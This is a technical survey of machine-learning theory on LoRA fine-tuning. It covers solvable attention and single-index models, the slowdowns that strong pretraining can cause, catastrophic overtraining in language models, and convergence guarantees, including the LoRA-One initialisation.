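In all these analyses, the frozen weights are given. Duranthon, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *High-Dimensional Theory of LoRA Fine-Tuning in a Solvable Attention Model*, worked out how the quality of pretraining affects the number of examples fine-tuning needs, by solving a model of one attention layer through both pretraining and fine-tuning.

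The layer has a single head, its queries and keys share one matrix, and its value matrix is the identity. A sequence consists of $T$ tokens with independent standard normal entries, which form the rows of a $T\times d$ matrix $X$. The attention scores are

$$\frac1d\,X\big(\hat S + ww^\top\big)X^\top,$$

minus their average over sequences, followed by the softmax. Pretraining learns the $d\times d$ matrix $\hat S$, which then stays frozen. Fine-tuning learns the vector $w$, which amounts to a rank-one LoRA correction with the same vector as both factors.

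A teacher of the same form supplies the labels, using a matrix $S_*$ for pretraining and $S_*+w_*w_*^\top$ for fine-tuning. In both stages it adds random noise to the scores, with strength set by the scalar $\Delta$. The student trains on order $d^2$ pretraining sequences and order $d$ fine-tuning sequences, in line with the number of unknowns at each stage. The main simulation used $0.1\,d^2$ and $3d$ sequences, which at a width of 4,096 would mean 1.7 million and 12,288.

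Order $d$ examples are too few to correct the errors in $\hat S$, which has order $d^2$ entries. A single direction $w$ cannot compensate for them either, because its overlap with the whole matrix shrinks like $1/\sqrt d$. The pretraining errors therefore act as extra noise during fine-tuning.

The size of that noise follows from a short calculation. For two different tokens $x_a$ and $x_b$, the frozen score differs from the teacher's old-task score by

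$$h_{ab} = \frac1d\,x_a^\top(\hat S - S_*)\,x_b - \xi_{ab},$$

where $\xi_{ab}$ is the teacher's noise, with variance $\Delta/2$. For a fixed matrix $E$ and independent standard normal vectors, $x_a^\top E x_b$ has mean zero and variance $\lVert E\rVert^2$, because each product of two entries contributes one squared entry of $E$. The variance of $h_{ab}$, which Duranthon and colleagues call the effective noise, is therefore

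$$\Delta_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\Delta}{2} + \frac{\lVert\hat S - S_*\rVert^2}{d^2} = \frac{\Delta}{2} + Q_0 - 2M + Q .$$

Here $Q_0 = \lVert S_*\rVert^2/d^2$ and $Q = \lVert\hat S\rVert^2/d^2$ are the scaled squared lengths of the two matrices, and $M$ is their scaled dot product. The variance is twice as large for a token's score with itself.

If the softmax is replaced by division by $T$, the effective noise is all that fine-tuning inherits from pretraining. Let $q = \lVert\hat w\rVert^2/d$ be the scaled squared length of the learned vector and $m = \hat w\cdot w_*/d$ its overlap with the teacher's, whose own scaled squared length is 1. Adding up the variances over all pairs of tokens gives a test error of

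$$\Big(1+\frac1T\Big)\big(\Delta_{\text{eff}} + 1 - 2m^2 + q^2\big).$$

(For the case without LoRA, the paper's coefficient on $\Delta_{\text{eff}}$ is slightly smaller than these variances give.) Effective noise makes $w_*$ harder to estimate, and it stays in the test error even when the estimate is perfect. With many fine-tuning examples per dimension, the squared error of $\hat w$ is roughly proportional to $\Delta_{\text{eff}}\,d/n$, so halving the effective noise roughly halves the number of examples needed for the same error. In simulations with the softmax restored, lower effective noise also reduced the number of examples needed for a given test error.

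The learning curves follow from $M$, $Q$, $m$ and $q$, which solve a small set of equations. The equations come from statistical physics methods that mathematicians have proved for similar models and conjecture to hold for this one. Simulations of both stages at a width of 150 agreed closely with the equations. This confirms the predicted error at the minimum of the loss, but training does not always reach that minimum. In one set of runs with high effective noise and weak regularisation, training from a random start usually failed to converge, so Duranthon and colleagues started it at the true $w_*$ instead.

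The comparison leaves out full fine-tuning. A penalised fit of all the weights might also need only on the order of $d$ examples, as it does in trace regression.

### Rescaling the frozen weights

Suppose $\Delta=0$, $Q_0=Q=2$ and $M=1$. The effective noise is then $0+2-2+2=2$. Setting $\hat S$ to zero would make $Q$ and $M$ zero and leave the noise at $Q_0=2$, so this pretraining does not help with the new task. In general, the frozen weights help only if $2M$ exceeds $Q$, so they must point in the right direction without being too large.

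Multiplying $\hat S$ by a number $\beta$ turns $Q$ into $\beta^2Q$ and $M$ into $\beta M$. The effective noise is then smallest at $\beta = M/Q$, where it equals $\Delta/2 + Q_0 - M^2/Q$. In the example $\beta$ is one half and the noise falls to $2 - 0.5 = 1.5$. With three tokens, the test errors are:

| Frozen weights | Effective noise | Test error without LoRA | Test error with a perfect rank-one update |
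|---|---|---|---|
| None ($\hat S=0$) | 2 | 4.00 | 2.67 |
| Pretrained, $M=1$ and $Q=2$ | 2 | 4.00 | 2.67 |
| The same, halved | 1.5 | 3.33 | 2.00 |
| Perfect ($\hat S=S_*$) | 0 | 1.33 | 0 |

Rescaling adds a single number, which one can tune on the new task without repeating the pretraining. Duranthon and colleagues found that rescaling also lowered the test error after LoRA when the softmax was in place, although the scale they chose was 0.8 times $M/Q$.

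Duranthon and colleagues also proposed choosing which sequences to label. Their rule is to pick, from a large pool, the sequences whose frozen scores are closest to zero, which nearly removes the part of the error that varies with these scores. This lowers the effective noise to $\Delta/2 + Q_0 - M^2/Q$, the same value as the best rescaling gives. Without the softmax, combining the two methods brings no further gain, because after the best rescaling the remaining error no longer depends on the frozen scores. In softmax simulations without rescaling, selection improved both the test error and the estimate of $w_*$, most clearly when the effective noise was high and only a small part of the pool could be labelled. The rule suits the model's simple Gaussian data, but they warned that the selected sequences cover only a narrow range of scores.

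### Fine-tuning on sequences seen in pretraining

Fine-tuning sometimes reuses inputs from pretraining with new labels. The model then has an advantage on those sequences, because pretraining has already pulled its scores towards the teacher's, noise included. Without the softmax, the effective noise on reused sequences is

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{eff}}}{(1+4V/T^2)^2},$$

where $V$ measures how easily the pretrained scores bend to fit a training example. For two tokens and $V=1$, an effective noise of 2 on new sequences becomes 0.5 on reused ones. As $V$ grows without limit, the model memorises its pretraining labels completely and the noise disappears.

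Weak regularisation in pretraining encourages this memorisation, so it helps fine-tuning find $w_*$. But overfitting also increases $\Delta_{\text{eff}}$, all of which remains in the error on new sequences. Duranthon and colleagues computed both effects for two tokens, with $0.2\,d^2$ pretraining sequences and $3d$ reused ones. The cosine between $\hat w$ and $w_*$ was highest when the pretraining penalty approached zero. The test error on both the old and new tasks was lowest at a penalty of about 0.3.

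The best pretraining thus depends on what the adapter is for. Regularising is better for accurate predictions, while letting pretraining overfit is better for recovering the direction $w_*$ itself, for example to use in a later model. In principle, the reused sequences determine $w_*$ exactly. The old and new labels of a sequence contain the same noise, so comparing them cancels it and leaves only the contribution of $w_*$, and $d$ such sequences are enough to recover the vector. If a model has memorised its pretraining data, its predictions can be used in place of the old labels.

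## Why stronger pre-training can slow LoRA down

Duranthon and colleagues found that better pretraining lowers the test error at the minimum of the fine-tuning loss, but their equations do not give the time training takes to reach it. Nwemadji, Loureiro and Barbier (2026), in *When pre-training hurts LoRA fine-tuning*, calculated this time in a simpler model and found that it can grow as pretraining improves. The closer the frozen weights are to the right answer, the longer LoRA takes to learn the direction of the correction.

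### A frozen vector that is too short

The teacher is a single-index model, in which the label depends on the input through one projection only:

$$y = \phi(\omega_*\cdot x).$$

The input $x$ has $d$ independent standard normal entries, $\omega_*$ is an unknown unit vector and $\phi$ is a fixed function. The student is

$$f(x) = \sigma\big((\mu\,\omega_* + u\,\omega)\cdot x\big).$$

The vector $\mu\omega_*$ represents the frozen pretrained weights. It points exactly along $\omega_*$, and the alignment $\mu$, between 0 and 1, sets its length. Training adjusts the number $u$ and the unit vector $\omega$, which correspond to LoRA's factors $B$ and $A$ at rank one. If $\sigma$ and $\phi$ are the same function, the student equals the teacher when $\omega = \omega_*$ and $u = 1-\mu$.

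This case of LoRA is unusual because the weights form a single vector, so a rank-one correction can be any vector. LoRA saves no parameters and can reach every solution that full fine-tuning can, so any difference between the two comes from writing the correction as a product. The pretrained vector is also wrong only in length. Multiplying it by $1/\mu$, much as Duranthon and colleagues rescaled their frozen weights, would solve the task with one trained number.

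Nwemadji and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent that uses each example only once, so the number of steps also determines the number of examples. With small steps, training follows the gradient of the expected loss, which depends on $\omega$ only through the overlap $m = \omega\cdot\omega_*$. A random unit vector in $d$ dimensions has an overlap of about $1/\sqrt d$. They started $u$ at the same small size, whereas ordinary LoRA starts it at zero.

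During the search phase, $u$ and $m$ are both far smaller than $\mu$. The descent phase begins when either becomes comparable to $\mu$. From then on, under some assumptions about the loss, the overlap approaches 1 or $-1$ exponentially fast.

### The exit time

In the search phase it is enough to keep the terms of the gradient that are proportional to $u$ or $m$:

$$\frac{du}{dt} = Bu + Am, \qquad \frac{dm}{dt} = Au .$$

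Time $t$ is the number of steps multiplied by the step size, and $A$ and $B$ depend on $\mu$, $\sigma$ and $\phi$. If both variables grow like $e^{\lambda t}$, the equations require $\lambda^2 = B\lambda + A^2$, whose positive solution is $\lambda = \tfrac12\big(B+\sqrt{B^2+4A^2}\big)$. Growing from $1/\sqrt d$ to a size that does not depend on $d$ means growing by a factor of about $\sqrt d$, which takes a time of $\log(\sqrt d)/\lambda$. The exit time is therefore

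$$t_{\text{exit}} \approx \frac{\tau}{2}\log d, \qquad \tau = \frac1\lambda = \frac{-B+\sqrt{B^2+4A^2}}{2A^2}.$$

Increasing the width from a thousand dimensions to a million only doubles the search time. The coefficient $A$ matters much more. When $B$ is negative and $A$ is small, $\tau$ is about $|B|/A^2$, so halving $A$ quadruples the search time.

### The linear case in numbers

Let $\sigma$ and $\phi$ both return their input unchanged. Half the expected squared error is then

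$$\tfrac12\lVert (1-\mu)\omega_* - u\,\omega\rVert^2 = \tfrac12\big[(1-\mu)^2 - 2(1-\mu)\,um + u^2\big],$$

and its gradient gives

$$\frac{du}{dt} = (1-\mu)m - u, \qquad \frac{dm}{dt} = (1-\mu)\,u\,(1-m^2).$$

The factor $1-m^2$ comes from keeping $\omega$ at length 1. For small $m$ it is close to 1, so $A = 1-\mu$ and $B = -1$.

| Alignment $\mu$ | Squared error before fine-tuning | $\tau$ | LoRA's exit time for $d=1{,}000$ | Time for full fine-tuning to cut the error 100-fold |
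|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 2.3 | 7.8 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 4.8 | 17 | 2.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 101 | 349 | 2.3 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 10,001 | 34,500 | 2.3 |

$\tau$ rises steeply because $m$ grows more slowly as $\mu$ approaches 1. The term $-u$ quickly pulls $u$ towards $(1-\mu)m$, and substituting this value into the second equation gives $dm/dt \approx (1-\mu)^2m$. The factor $1-\mu$ is squared because it appears in the gradients for both $u$ and $\omega$. Nwemadji and colleagues compare the search to a particle rolling off a hilltop against friction, where the hilltop becomes flat as $\mu$ approaches 1.

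A student with $\mu=0.9$ starts with a much smaller error than one with $\mu=0.2$, but the $\mu=0.2$ student soon overtakes it. In a numerical solution of the two equations with $u$ and $m$ both starting at $1/\sqrt{1000}$, the error of the $\mu=0.2$ student falls below 0.01 at about $t=11$. The $\mu=0.9$ student starts at 0.01 and hardly improves for the next few hundred units of time. It is also slow near the solution, where $1-m$ shrinks like $e^{-2(1-\mu)^2t}$.

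Real pretrained weights also point partly in the wrong direction. Nwemadji and colleagues considered a frozen vector $\mu\omega_* + (1-\mu)\xi$, with $\xi$ a random unit vector, and argued that $\xi$ leaves the dynamics of $u$ and $m$ unchanged. That isn't quite right in the linear case, because the gradient pushes $\omega$ towards $-\xi$ as strongly as towards $\omega_*$, which makes the gap to close $\sqrt2$ times as long. At $\mu=0.9$ the longer gap lowers $\tau$ from 101 to 51, but $\tau$ still goes to infinity as $\mu$ approaches 1.

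The delay also depends on the loss. With the correlation loss $1-y f(x)$, the linear student's expected loss is $1-\mu-um$. Its gradient does not contain $\mu$, and $\tau$ is 1 for every alignment. But this loss keeps falling as $u$ grows, so the student never converges to the right length.

### Full fine-tuning of the same model

Nwemadji and colleagues did not analyse full fine-tuning, but in the linear case the calculation takes two lines. Train a vector $w$ directly, starting from $\mu\omega_*$. Gradient descent with small steps gives

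$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \omega_* - w, \qquad \lVert w-\omega_*\rVert^2 = (1-\mu)^2e^{-2t}.$$

The error shrinks at the same rate for every $\mu$, and stronger pretraining only helps. Reaching an error of 0.0001 takes 2.3 units of time starting from $\mu=0.9$ and 4.4 starting from $\mu=0.2$.

The same gap, $(1-\mu)\omega_*$, drives training in both methods. In full fine-tuning the gap is the gradient, so the weights move straight along it. In LoRA, the gradient for $u$ is the gap's projection on $\omega$, which is tiny at first because $\omega$ starts in a random direction. The gradient for $\omega$ is the gap multiplied by $u$, which is also tiny at first. Each factor therefore grows slowly while the other is small, and a smaller gap slows both further.

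The comparison gives every parameter the same step size, and tuning the step sizes can recover part of the lost speed. If $\omega$ learns $c$ times as fast as $u$, the growth rate for strong alignment becomes about $c(1-\mu)^2$, as long as that number is small. With $c=100$, the student with $\mu=0.9$ gets a $\tau$ of 1.6, the same as a student with no pretraining at equal rates. Raising the rate for $u$ alone does nothing, because $u$ already keeps up with $m$. Larger steps for $\omega$ also amplify the sampling noise, which the small-step equations leave out. A better starting direction for $\omega$ would shorten the search without amplifying the noise.

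### Learning time and the best solution

The slowdown is compatible with the result of Duranthon and colleagues, which concerns the lowest error that fine-tuning can reach. In the single-index model, that error is zero however weak the pretraining was, because the labels contain no noise and a perfect correction exists for every $\mu$. The strength of pretraining therefore changes only the time needed to reach zero error. In a real fine-tuning run with a fixed budget, it affects both the lowest reachable error and the time needed to reach it.

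Even within the linear model, more pretraining does not always mean a longer wait for a given accuracy. The wait is longest for a student that starts just short of that accuracy. For a target squared error of 0.001, a student with $\mu=0.97$ starts at 0.0009 and needs no fine-tuning, while one with $\mu=0.96$ starts at 0.0016 and has a $\tau$ of 626.

Nwemadji and colleagues extended the linear model to a two-layer network with several neurons and found that the escape time did not depend on the LoRA rank. They tried ranks 1, 3, 6 and 9 in a network with ten neurons and a quadratic activation function. The rank determined the final loss, but when the search ended was determined by the pretrained weights.

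### Alignments at which the search never ends

For the activation functions erf and sigmoid, $\tau$ rises steadily with $\mu$, as in the linear case. For ReLU, $\max(0,z)$, it falls slightly until $\mu$ reaches about 0.2 and then rises. The pattern is less regular for Hermite polynomials, a family in which any two members are uncorrelated under a normal distribution. The first three after the constant are $z$, $z^2-1$ and $z^3-3z$. Nwemadji and colleagues proved that if $\sigma$ and $\phi$ are the same Hermite polynomial of odd degree 3 or more, $A=0$ for at least one alignment between 0 and 1, where the exit time is infinite. Among even degrees, they found no such alignment for 2 and 6, but two for 10.

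The cubic case shows why. Write $h = \mu+um$ for the length of the student's weight vector along $\omega_*$ and $r$ for its total squared length. Half the expected squared error is

$$3 + \tfrac12\big(15r^3-18r^2+9r\big) - 6h^3 .$$

Growth along $\omega_*$ increases $h$, which lowers the last term, but it also increases $r$, which raises the middle term. In rescaled time, the net effect is $A = \mu^2+2\mu^3-\tfrac12\mu-\tfrac52\mu^5$, which is zero at $\mu\approx0.321$. The formula for $\tau$ gives about 214 at $\mu=0.2$ and 43,000 at $\mu=0.325$. In a simulation at $\mu=0.325$, the overlap was only about 0.04 after 250,000 epochs.

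LoRA's product form is only part of the cause. With matching activations, $A$ is the size of the full gradient at the pretrained weights, so full fine-tuning started exactly at 0.321 would not move either. The two methods differ just above that point. Starting from 0.325, full fine-tuning reaches a length of 0.9 in about seven units of the same rescaled time, because it moves away from the stationary point exponentially fast.

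When $\mu$ is below 0.321, leaving the search phase does not lead the student to the teacher. $A$ is negative, so $u$ and $m$ grow with opposite signs and the correction shortens the student's weight vector. The loss has a local minimum at zero length, separated from the teacher by a barrier at length 0.321. Gradient descent from $\mu=0.2$ with small steps therefore ends with a student that outputs zero, whether it trains all the weights or only the correction. The proof that the descent phase recovers the teacher assumes that the loss is convex in $u$ once $\omega$ has aligned, which is not true for the cubic function.

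Nwemadji and colleagues proposed training on squared labels first, then switching to the original labels once the search phase ends. The square of any Hermite polynomial contains a constant and a degree-2 component, and gradient descent generally learns lower-degree components more easily. At $\mu=0.325$, the overlap left the search phase within 20,000 epochs. They switched labels at about 85,000 epochs, and after a long plateau the student recovered the teacher. For linear and erf students, squared labels reversed the trend, so stronger alignment led to a faster exit from the search phase.

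However, the easier component cannot be the reason when the function is odd. Replacing $x$ by $-x$ leaves a squared label unchanged but flips the sign of the student's output, so the two are uncorrelated. A linear student therefore does best on squared labels by outputting zero, and training turns $\omega$ towards the teacher's axis to cancel the pretrained weight. Stronger pretraining leaves more to cancel, so the exit is faster. Meanwhile, the squared error on the original labels rises from $(1-\mu)^2$ towards 1. After the switch, $u$ only has to change sign, which is quick in the linear case because $\omega$ already lies along the teacher's axis.

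### Tests on vision transformers

To look for the effect outside the solvable model, Nwemadji and colleagues pretrained small vision transformers on one image task, saved checkpoints during pre-training and fine-tuned each checkpoint with LoRA on another task. They applied LoRA to the attention projections and also trained the classification head. In one experiment, they pretrained on handwritten letters (EMNIST) and fine-tuned on 5,000 images of clothing (FashionMNIST). In another, they pretrained on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned on 1,000 photographs of house numbers (SVHN).

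| Tasks | Pretraining epoch | Accuracy on the first task | Second task, after 20 epochs of LoRA | Second task, after 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST → FashionMNIST | 2 | 87.52% | 77.88% | 78.97% |
| | 5 | 91.13% | 79.64% | 80.24% |
| | 100 | 93.30% | 76.91% | 77.49% |
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 50 | 73.10% | 27.38% | 40.33% |
| | 100 | 75.26% | 26.52% | 37.46% |
| | 200 | 76.02% | 23.94% | 35.63% |

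The checkpoint that was best at classifying letters adapted worst. After adaptation it scored 2.75 points lower than the epoch-5 checkpoint, a gap several times the variation between runs. The effect was strongest in a third experiment, on letters rotated by 25 degrees and blurred with noise, where late checkpoints adapted more slowly and ended with lower scores.

These results fit the theory less well than they appear to, because the theory predicts a delay after which every student reaches the same solution. On FashionMNIST, the gap between the checkpoints from epochs 5 and 100 was 2.73 points after 20 epochs of fine-tuning and 2.75 after 100. On SVHN, the gap between the earliest and latest checkpoints widened from 3.4 to 4.7 points. The lagging students seem more likely to be reaching a worse solution than reaching the same one late, although a search phase much longer than 100 epochs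 would produce the same pattern.

The experiments also have no full fine-tuning control. Long training on letters may produce features that suit little else, which would hurt any method of adaptation. According to the linear calculation, full fine-tuning from the same checkpoints should show no delay, so running it would directly test whether the product form causes the delay.

### Overtraining in language models

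Nwemadji and colleagues say their result is consistent with an effect seen in language models. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, and fine-tuned each on the instruction data set Anthropic-HH. The base model kept improving with more pretraining, but the fine-tuned model did not. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint from 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3 per cent lower than the one from 2.3 trillion on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and about 2 per cent lower on the science questions of ARC. The 3-trillion checkpoint did no better than one from 1.5 trillion. They called this effect catastrophic overtraining, and did not see it in models with 7 billion weights pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

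Their explanation is that longer pretraining makes the weights more fragile. In models with 15 to 90 million weights, both adding random noise of a fixed size and fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate damaged predictions more after longer pretraining. Once this damage grows faster than the base model improves, more pretraining makes the fine-tuned model worse.

A two-layer linear network reproduces the pattern. Pretraining learns the singular values $\sigma_1 > \sigma_2 > \dots$ of a target matrix one at a time. The new task has the same singular vectors but different singular values $\sigma_i'$. Fine-tuning moves each direction that pretraining has learned from $\sigma_i$ to $\sigma_i'$. The other directions stay near zero because both layers are tiny there and each layer's gradient is proportional to the other layer, as in LoRA's search phase. After fine-tuning, direction $i$ therefore contributes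 $(\sigma_i'-\sigma_i)^2$ to the pretraining loss if pretraining learned it, and $\sigma_i^2$ if not. Learning it does net harm when $\sigma_i'$ exceeds $2\sigma_i$. With $\sigma_i=1$ and $\sigma_i'=2.5$, for example, its contribution is 2.25 instead of 1.

On the new task, longer pretraining helps the same network and never hurts it, because fine-tuning can adjust every direction the network has learned. The theory explains forgetting but not the drop on AlpacaEval. It is also nearly the reverse of the single-index result, where the old and new tasks agree but the correction barely moves.

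Several papers from 2026 trace overtraining to how pretraining ends. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, measured how much a model's predictions change when noise perturbs its weights. In two models whose learning rate stayed constant for most of pretraining, this sensitivity was flat until the rate began to fall and then rose sharply. In one of them, SmolLM3-3B, forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point. They did not claim causation. The learning rate is unlikely to fully explain the rise in sensitivity, because Springer and colleagues lowered it to zero in all their small models and still found that sensitivity grew with the number of tokens.

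Changing the learning-rate schedule gives more direct evidence. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, pretrained models with 1 and 8 billion weights at a constant learning rate and compared them with models trained on the best of several decaying schedules. The constant-rate models scored 1.7 and 0.8 points lower on average before fine-tuning, but 0.3 and 1.1 points higher after it.

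Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), who include some of the original authors, pretrained models with an optimiser that favours weights whose loss changes little under small perturbations (*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*). In a model with 60 million weights, fine-tuning on code then raised the pretraining loss by 0.1 instead of 0.5. For OLMo-2-1B, using the optimiser only for a final 50 billion tokens cut forgetting after mathematics training by 31 per cent.

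More gradual fine-tuning can also prevent the decline. Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, reproduced the decline in OLMo-1B, then shifted gradually from the pretraining loss to the instruction loss instead of changing the data abruptly. With this change, performance held steady or rose with longer pretraining. The best result on the instruction dataset Tulu-v1 came from the last checkpoint, so the model had not lost its ability to adapt after 3 trillion tokens of pretraining.

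All these remedies limit how much fine-tuning disturbs the pretrained weights, and Rofin and colleagues recommend the smallest fine-tuning learning rate that still does well on the new task. Following that advice would prolong LoRA's search phase, because halving the step size doubles the number of steps needed to escape it.

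## How quickly LoRA is guaranteed to converge

The search phase in the single-index model comes from training a product of two factors. Several theorems bound how long it takes to train such a product when the factors are whole matrices. They differ in where the factors start and in what they assume about the data and the loss.

### A saddle point at zero

Suppose the correction is a single number, $p = ba$, and the task needs it to be 1. The loss $\tfrac12(p-1)^2$ is convex in $p$, but $\tfrac12(ba-1)^2$ is not convex in $a$ and $b$. It is 0 at $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ but $\tfrac12$ at their midpoint, $(0,0)$, whereas a convex function is never higher at a midpoint than at both ends.

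For matrices, let $G$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the adapted weight matrix. The gradient is $GA^\top$ for $B$ and $B^\top G$ for $A$, and both are zero when $A$ and $B$ are zero. This holds for any loss, as Mu and Klabjan (2026) point out in *On the Convergence Rate of LoRA Gradient Descent*, so training could in principle end at zero even if the best weights are far away. But if $G$ is not zero at the pretrained weights, this point is a saddle, because small factors $A$ and $B$ change the loss by about $\langle G, BA\rangle$, the sum of the products of matching entries, which is negative for a suitable choice of $A$ and $B$.

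Ordinary LoRA starts near the saddle, with $B=0$ and $A$ random. Its first step therefore changes only $B$, using $r$ random linear combinations of the columns of $G$. The smaller the entries of $A$, the closer the start is to the saddle.

### How a random start finds its direction

While both factors are small, their product barely changes the model, so $G$ stays nearly constant. Take one singular value $s$ of $-G$, with left singular vector $u$ and right singular vector $v$, and write $b = B^\top u$ and $a = Av$ for the parts of the factors along them. With small steps,

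$$\frac{db}{dt} = s\,a, \qquad \frac{da}{dt} = s\,b .$$

The sum $a+b$ grows like $e^{st}$ and the difference shrinks like $e^{-st}$, so the directions with the largest singular values win. (Nwemadji and colleagues found the slower rate $s^2$ because one of their factors always has length 1, which is large compared with a small gap $s$.)

Xu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of LoRA*, proved that this picture lasts long enough to matter. Their pretrained model is a product of two matrices, $W_2W_1$, that equals the old target exactly. The new target differs by $\sigma uv^\top$, where $u$ and $v$ are already singular vectors of the old one. LoRA adapts both matrices. If $\sigma_W$ is the larger of the two pretrained singular values in that direction, training needs a time of

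$$\frac{c_1\log(1/\alpha) + c_2\log(L_0/\alpha)}{\sigma\,\sigma_W}$$

to bring the loss from $L_0$ down to at most $2\alpha^{c_3}$, where $\alpha$ is the standard deviation of the random starting entries and $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ do not depend on $\alpha$. During the first part of this time the factors turn towards the right direction, and during the second the loss falls exponentially. For a change of a given size, stronger pretrained weights in that direction speed up training, because they multiply the gradient.

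Starting from a smaller $\alpha$ therefore adds little training time. Reducing $\alpha$ from $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-5}$ raises $\log(1/\alpha)$ by two thirds. In simulations with a $10\times10$ target, the loss levelled off at a lower value for smaller $\alpha$. When Xu and colleagues adapted the last layer of an image classifier, ResNet-50, to CIFAR-10 with $\alpha$ between 1 and 0.025, smaller values also gave lower training and validation losses.

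The theorem requires the two pretrained singular values to differ. The adapter that grows faster then accounts for nearly all of the learning, and the problem reduces to a single product.

### Starting from the first full gradient

If the first steps of training find the singular vectors of $-G$, a method can instead compute them directly and start training from them. Zhang, Liu and Chen (2025), in *LoRA-One*, built an algorithm on this idea and proved convergence for a one-layer model.

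In the linear version, the pretrained model returns $W_0x$ and the labels are $(W_0+C)x$ without noise, where $C$ is the required change, of rank $r^*$. The inputs have independent directions of equal variance. With squared loss and $N$ examples, the first gradient of full fine-tuning satisfies

$$-G = \frac1N\sum_{i} (Cx_i)\,x_i^\top = C\,\hat\Sigma, \qquad \hat\Sigma = \frac1N\sum_i x_ix_i^\top .$$

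With enough data, $\hat\Sigma$ is close to the identity, so $-G$ is close to $C$. One step of full fine-tuning with step size 1 then nearly solves the task.

LoRA-One takes the singular value decomposition $-G = USV^\top$, keeps the $r$ largest singular values, and sets

$$B_0 = \sqrt\gamma\;U_rS_r^{1/2}, \qquad A_0 = \sqrt\gamma\;S_r^{1/2}V_r^\top .$$

The product of the two factors is $\gamma$ times the best rank-$r$ approximation of $-G$. Both factors start at full size, away from the saddle. Xu and colleagues also proposed an initialisation aligned with the singular vectors, but they kept $B=0$, so the factors still have to grow before the loss falls.

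In the linear model, $C\hat\Sigma$ has rank $r^*$, so the truncation loses nothing if $r\ge r^*$, and the starting error comes only from $\hat\Sigma$. Let $\kappa$ be the largest singular value of $C$ divided by its smallest nonzero one. The theorem requires $\hat\Sigma$ to be within $1/(2\kappa)$ of the identity, or closer if $\kappa$ is large. For normal inputs, the distance is about $2\sqrt{d/N}+d/N$. When $\kappa=1$, 20 examples per input dimension are enough, but when $\kappa=10$, at least 1,640 are needed.

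A random start has to find the same subspace by itself. Zhang and colleagues proved that the columns of $B$ lie in the column space of $C$ from the first step onwards. $A$ takes longer, because its random components in other directions keep their size until the useful ones outgrow them. The useful part starts about $\sqrt d$ times smaller than the whole, so aligning $A$ to within an error $\theta$ takes about

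$$\frac{\ln(\sqrt d/\theta)}{\ln(1+\eta s)}$$

steps, where $s$ is the smallest nonzero singular value of $G$. For $d=1{,}000$, $\theta=0.1$ and $\eta s=0.01$, that is about 580 steps. The theorem also requires $r\ge 2r^*$ and a very small start. If the largest singular value of $G$ is 1 and the smallest is one half, the entries of $A$ must be of order $10^{-9}$, leaving constants aside, while a common choice is about 0.03.

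### From a good start to the solution

After the start, gradient descent still has to remove the remaining error. Its speed in each direction depends on the singular value. In the one-number example with target $s$, the product $p=ba$ near the solution follows

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = (a^2+b^2)(s-p) \approx 2s\,(s-p),$$

so a direction with a singular value ten times smaller takes ten times as long. Dividing the gradient for $a$ by $b^2$ and the gradient for $b$ by $a^2$ changes the rate to 2 for every $s$. The matrix version multiplies the two gradients by $(B^\top B)^{-1}$ and $(AA^\top)^{-1}$, which is called preconditioning. It cannot begin from ordinary LoRA's start, because $B^\top B$ has no inverse when $B=0$.

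With this method and the starting factors above, Zhang and colleagues proved linear convergence, which means that the error shrinks by at least a constant factor at every step:

$$\lVert B_tA_t - C\rVert \le \left(1-\frac{\eta}{4}\right)^{t}\rho\,s_{r^*}, \qquad \rho\le\frac1{20}.$$

Here $s_{r^*}$ is the smallest nonzero singular value of $C$. With $\eta=0.5$, the error falls tenfold about every 17 steps, whatever $\kappa$ is. The result extends beyond the linear model to a layer followed by ReLU. The ReLU case uses $\gamma=2$ because ReLU passes on the gradient for only half of normally distributed inputs, which halves the first gradient.

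The theorem's conditions are demanding: standard normal inputs, squared loss, labels without noise and an adapter of exactly the right rank. The change to each neuron must also be at most of order $1/(\kappa r^*)$ of that neuron's weights. Ignoring constants, the stated probability is useful only when the number of input vectors, $N$, exceeds about $d\,(r^*\kappa)^2\ln(dk)$, where $k$ is the number of outputs. For $d=k=4{,}096$, $r^*=8$ and $\kappa=10$, this is about 440 million. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned on about 100,000 texts, although each text supplies one vector per token.

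The condition on the inputs matters most when applying the idea elsewhere. If the inputs have covariance $\Sigma$, then $-G\approx C\Sigma$, and the negative gradient is weighted towards the directions in which the inputs vary most. For one output with $C=(1,1)$ and input variances of 1 and 9, the first negative gradient points along $(1,9)$, 39 degrees away from $C$. Training can still correct this, so a poor first gradient slows training but doesn't rule out a good solution.

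### LoRA-One on language models

In practice, LoRA-One estimates the gradient on a sampled batch, divides its singular values by the largest one, and scales them with a tuned constant. It then trains with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, and leaves out the preconditioner, so the experiments test the starting point but not the convergence theorem.

Zhang and colleagues first tested how much one gradient step improves a model. They took T5-base, a language model pretrained to turn one text into another, and tuned the step size. They estimated the full gradient from 2,048 examples and its rank-8 version from only 8 examples. The last two rows of the table show ordinary training at rank 8. CoLA tests whether a model can tell if a sentence is grammatical.

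| T5-base | SST-2 | CoLA | QNLI | MRPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 89.79% | 59.03% | 49.28% | 63.48% |
| One full gradient step | 90.94% | 69.13% | 70.35% | 68.38% |
| One step, rank 8 | 89.91% | 69.22% | 76.31% | 68.38% |
| LoRA, trained | 94.04% | 72.84% | 93.02% | 68.38% |
| LoRA-One, trained | 94.53% | 82.04% | 93.37% | 87.83% |

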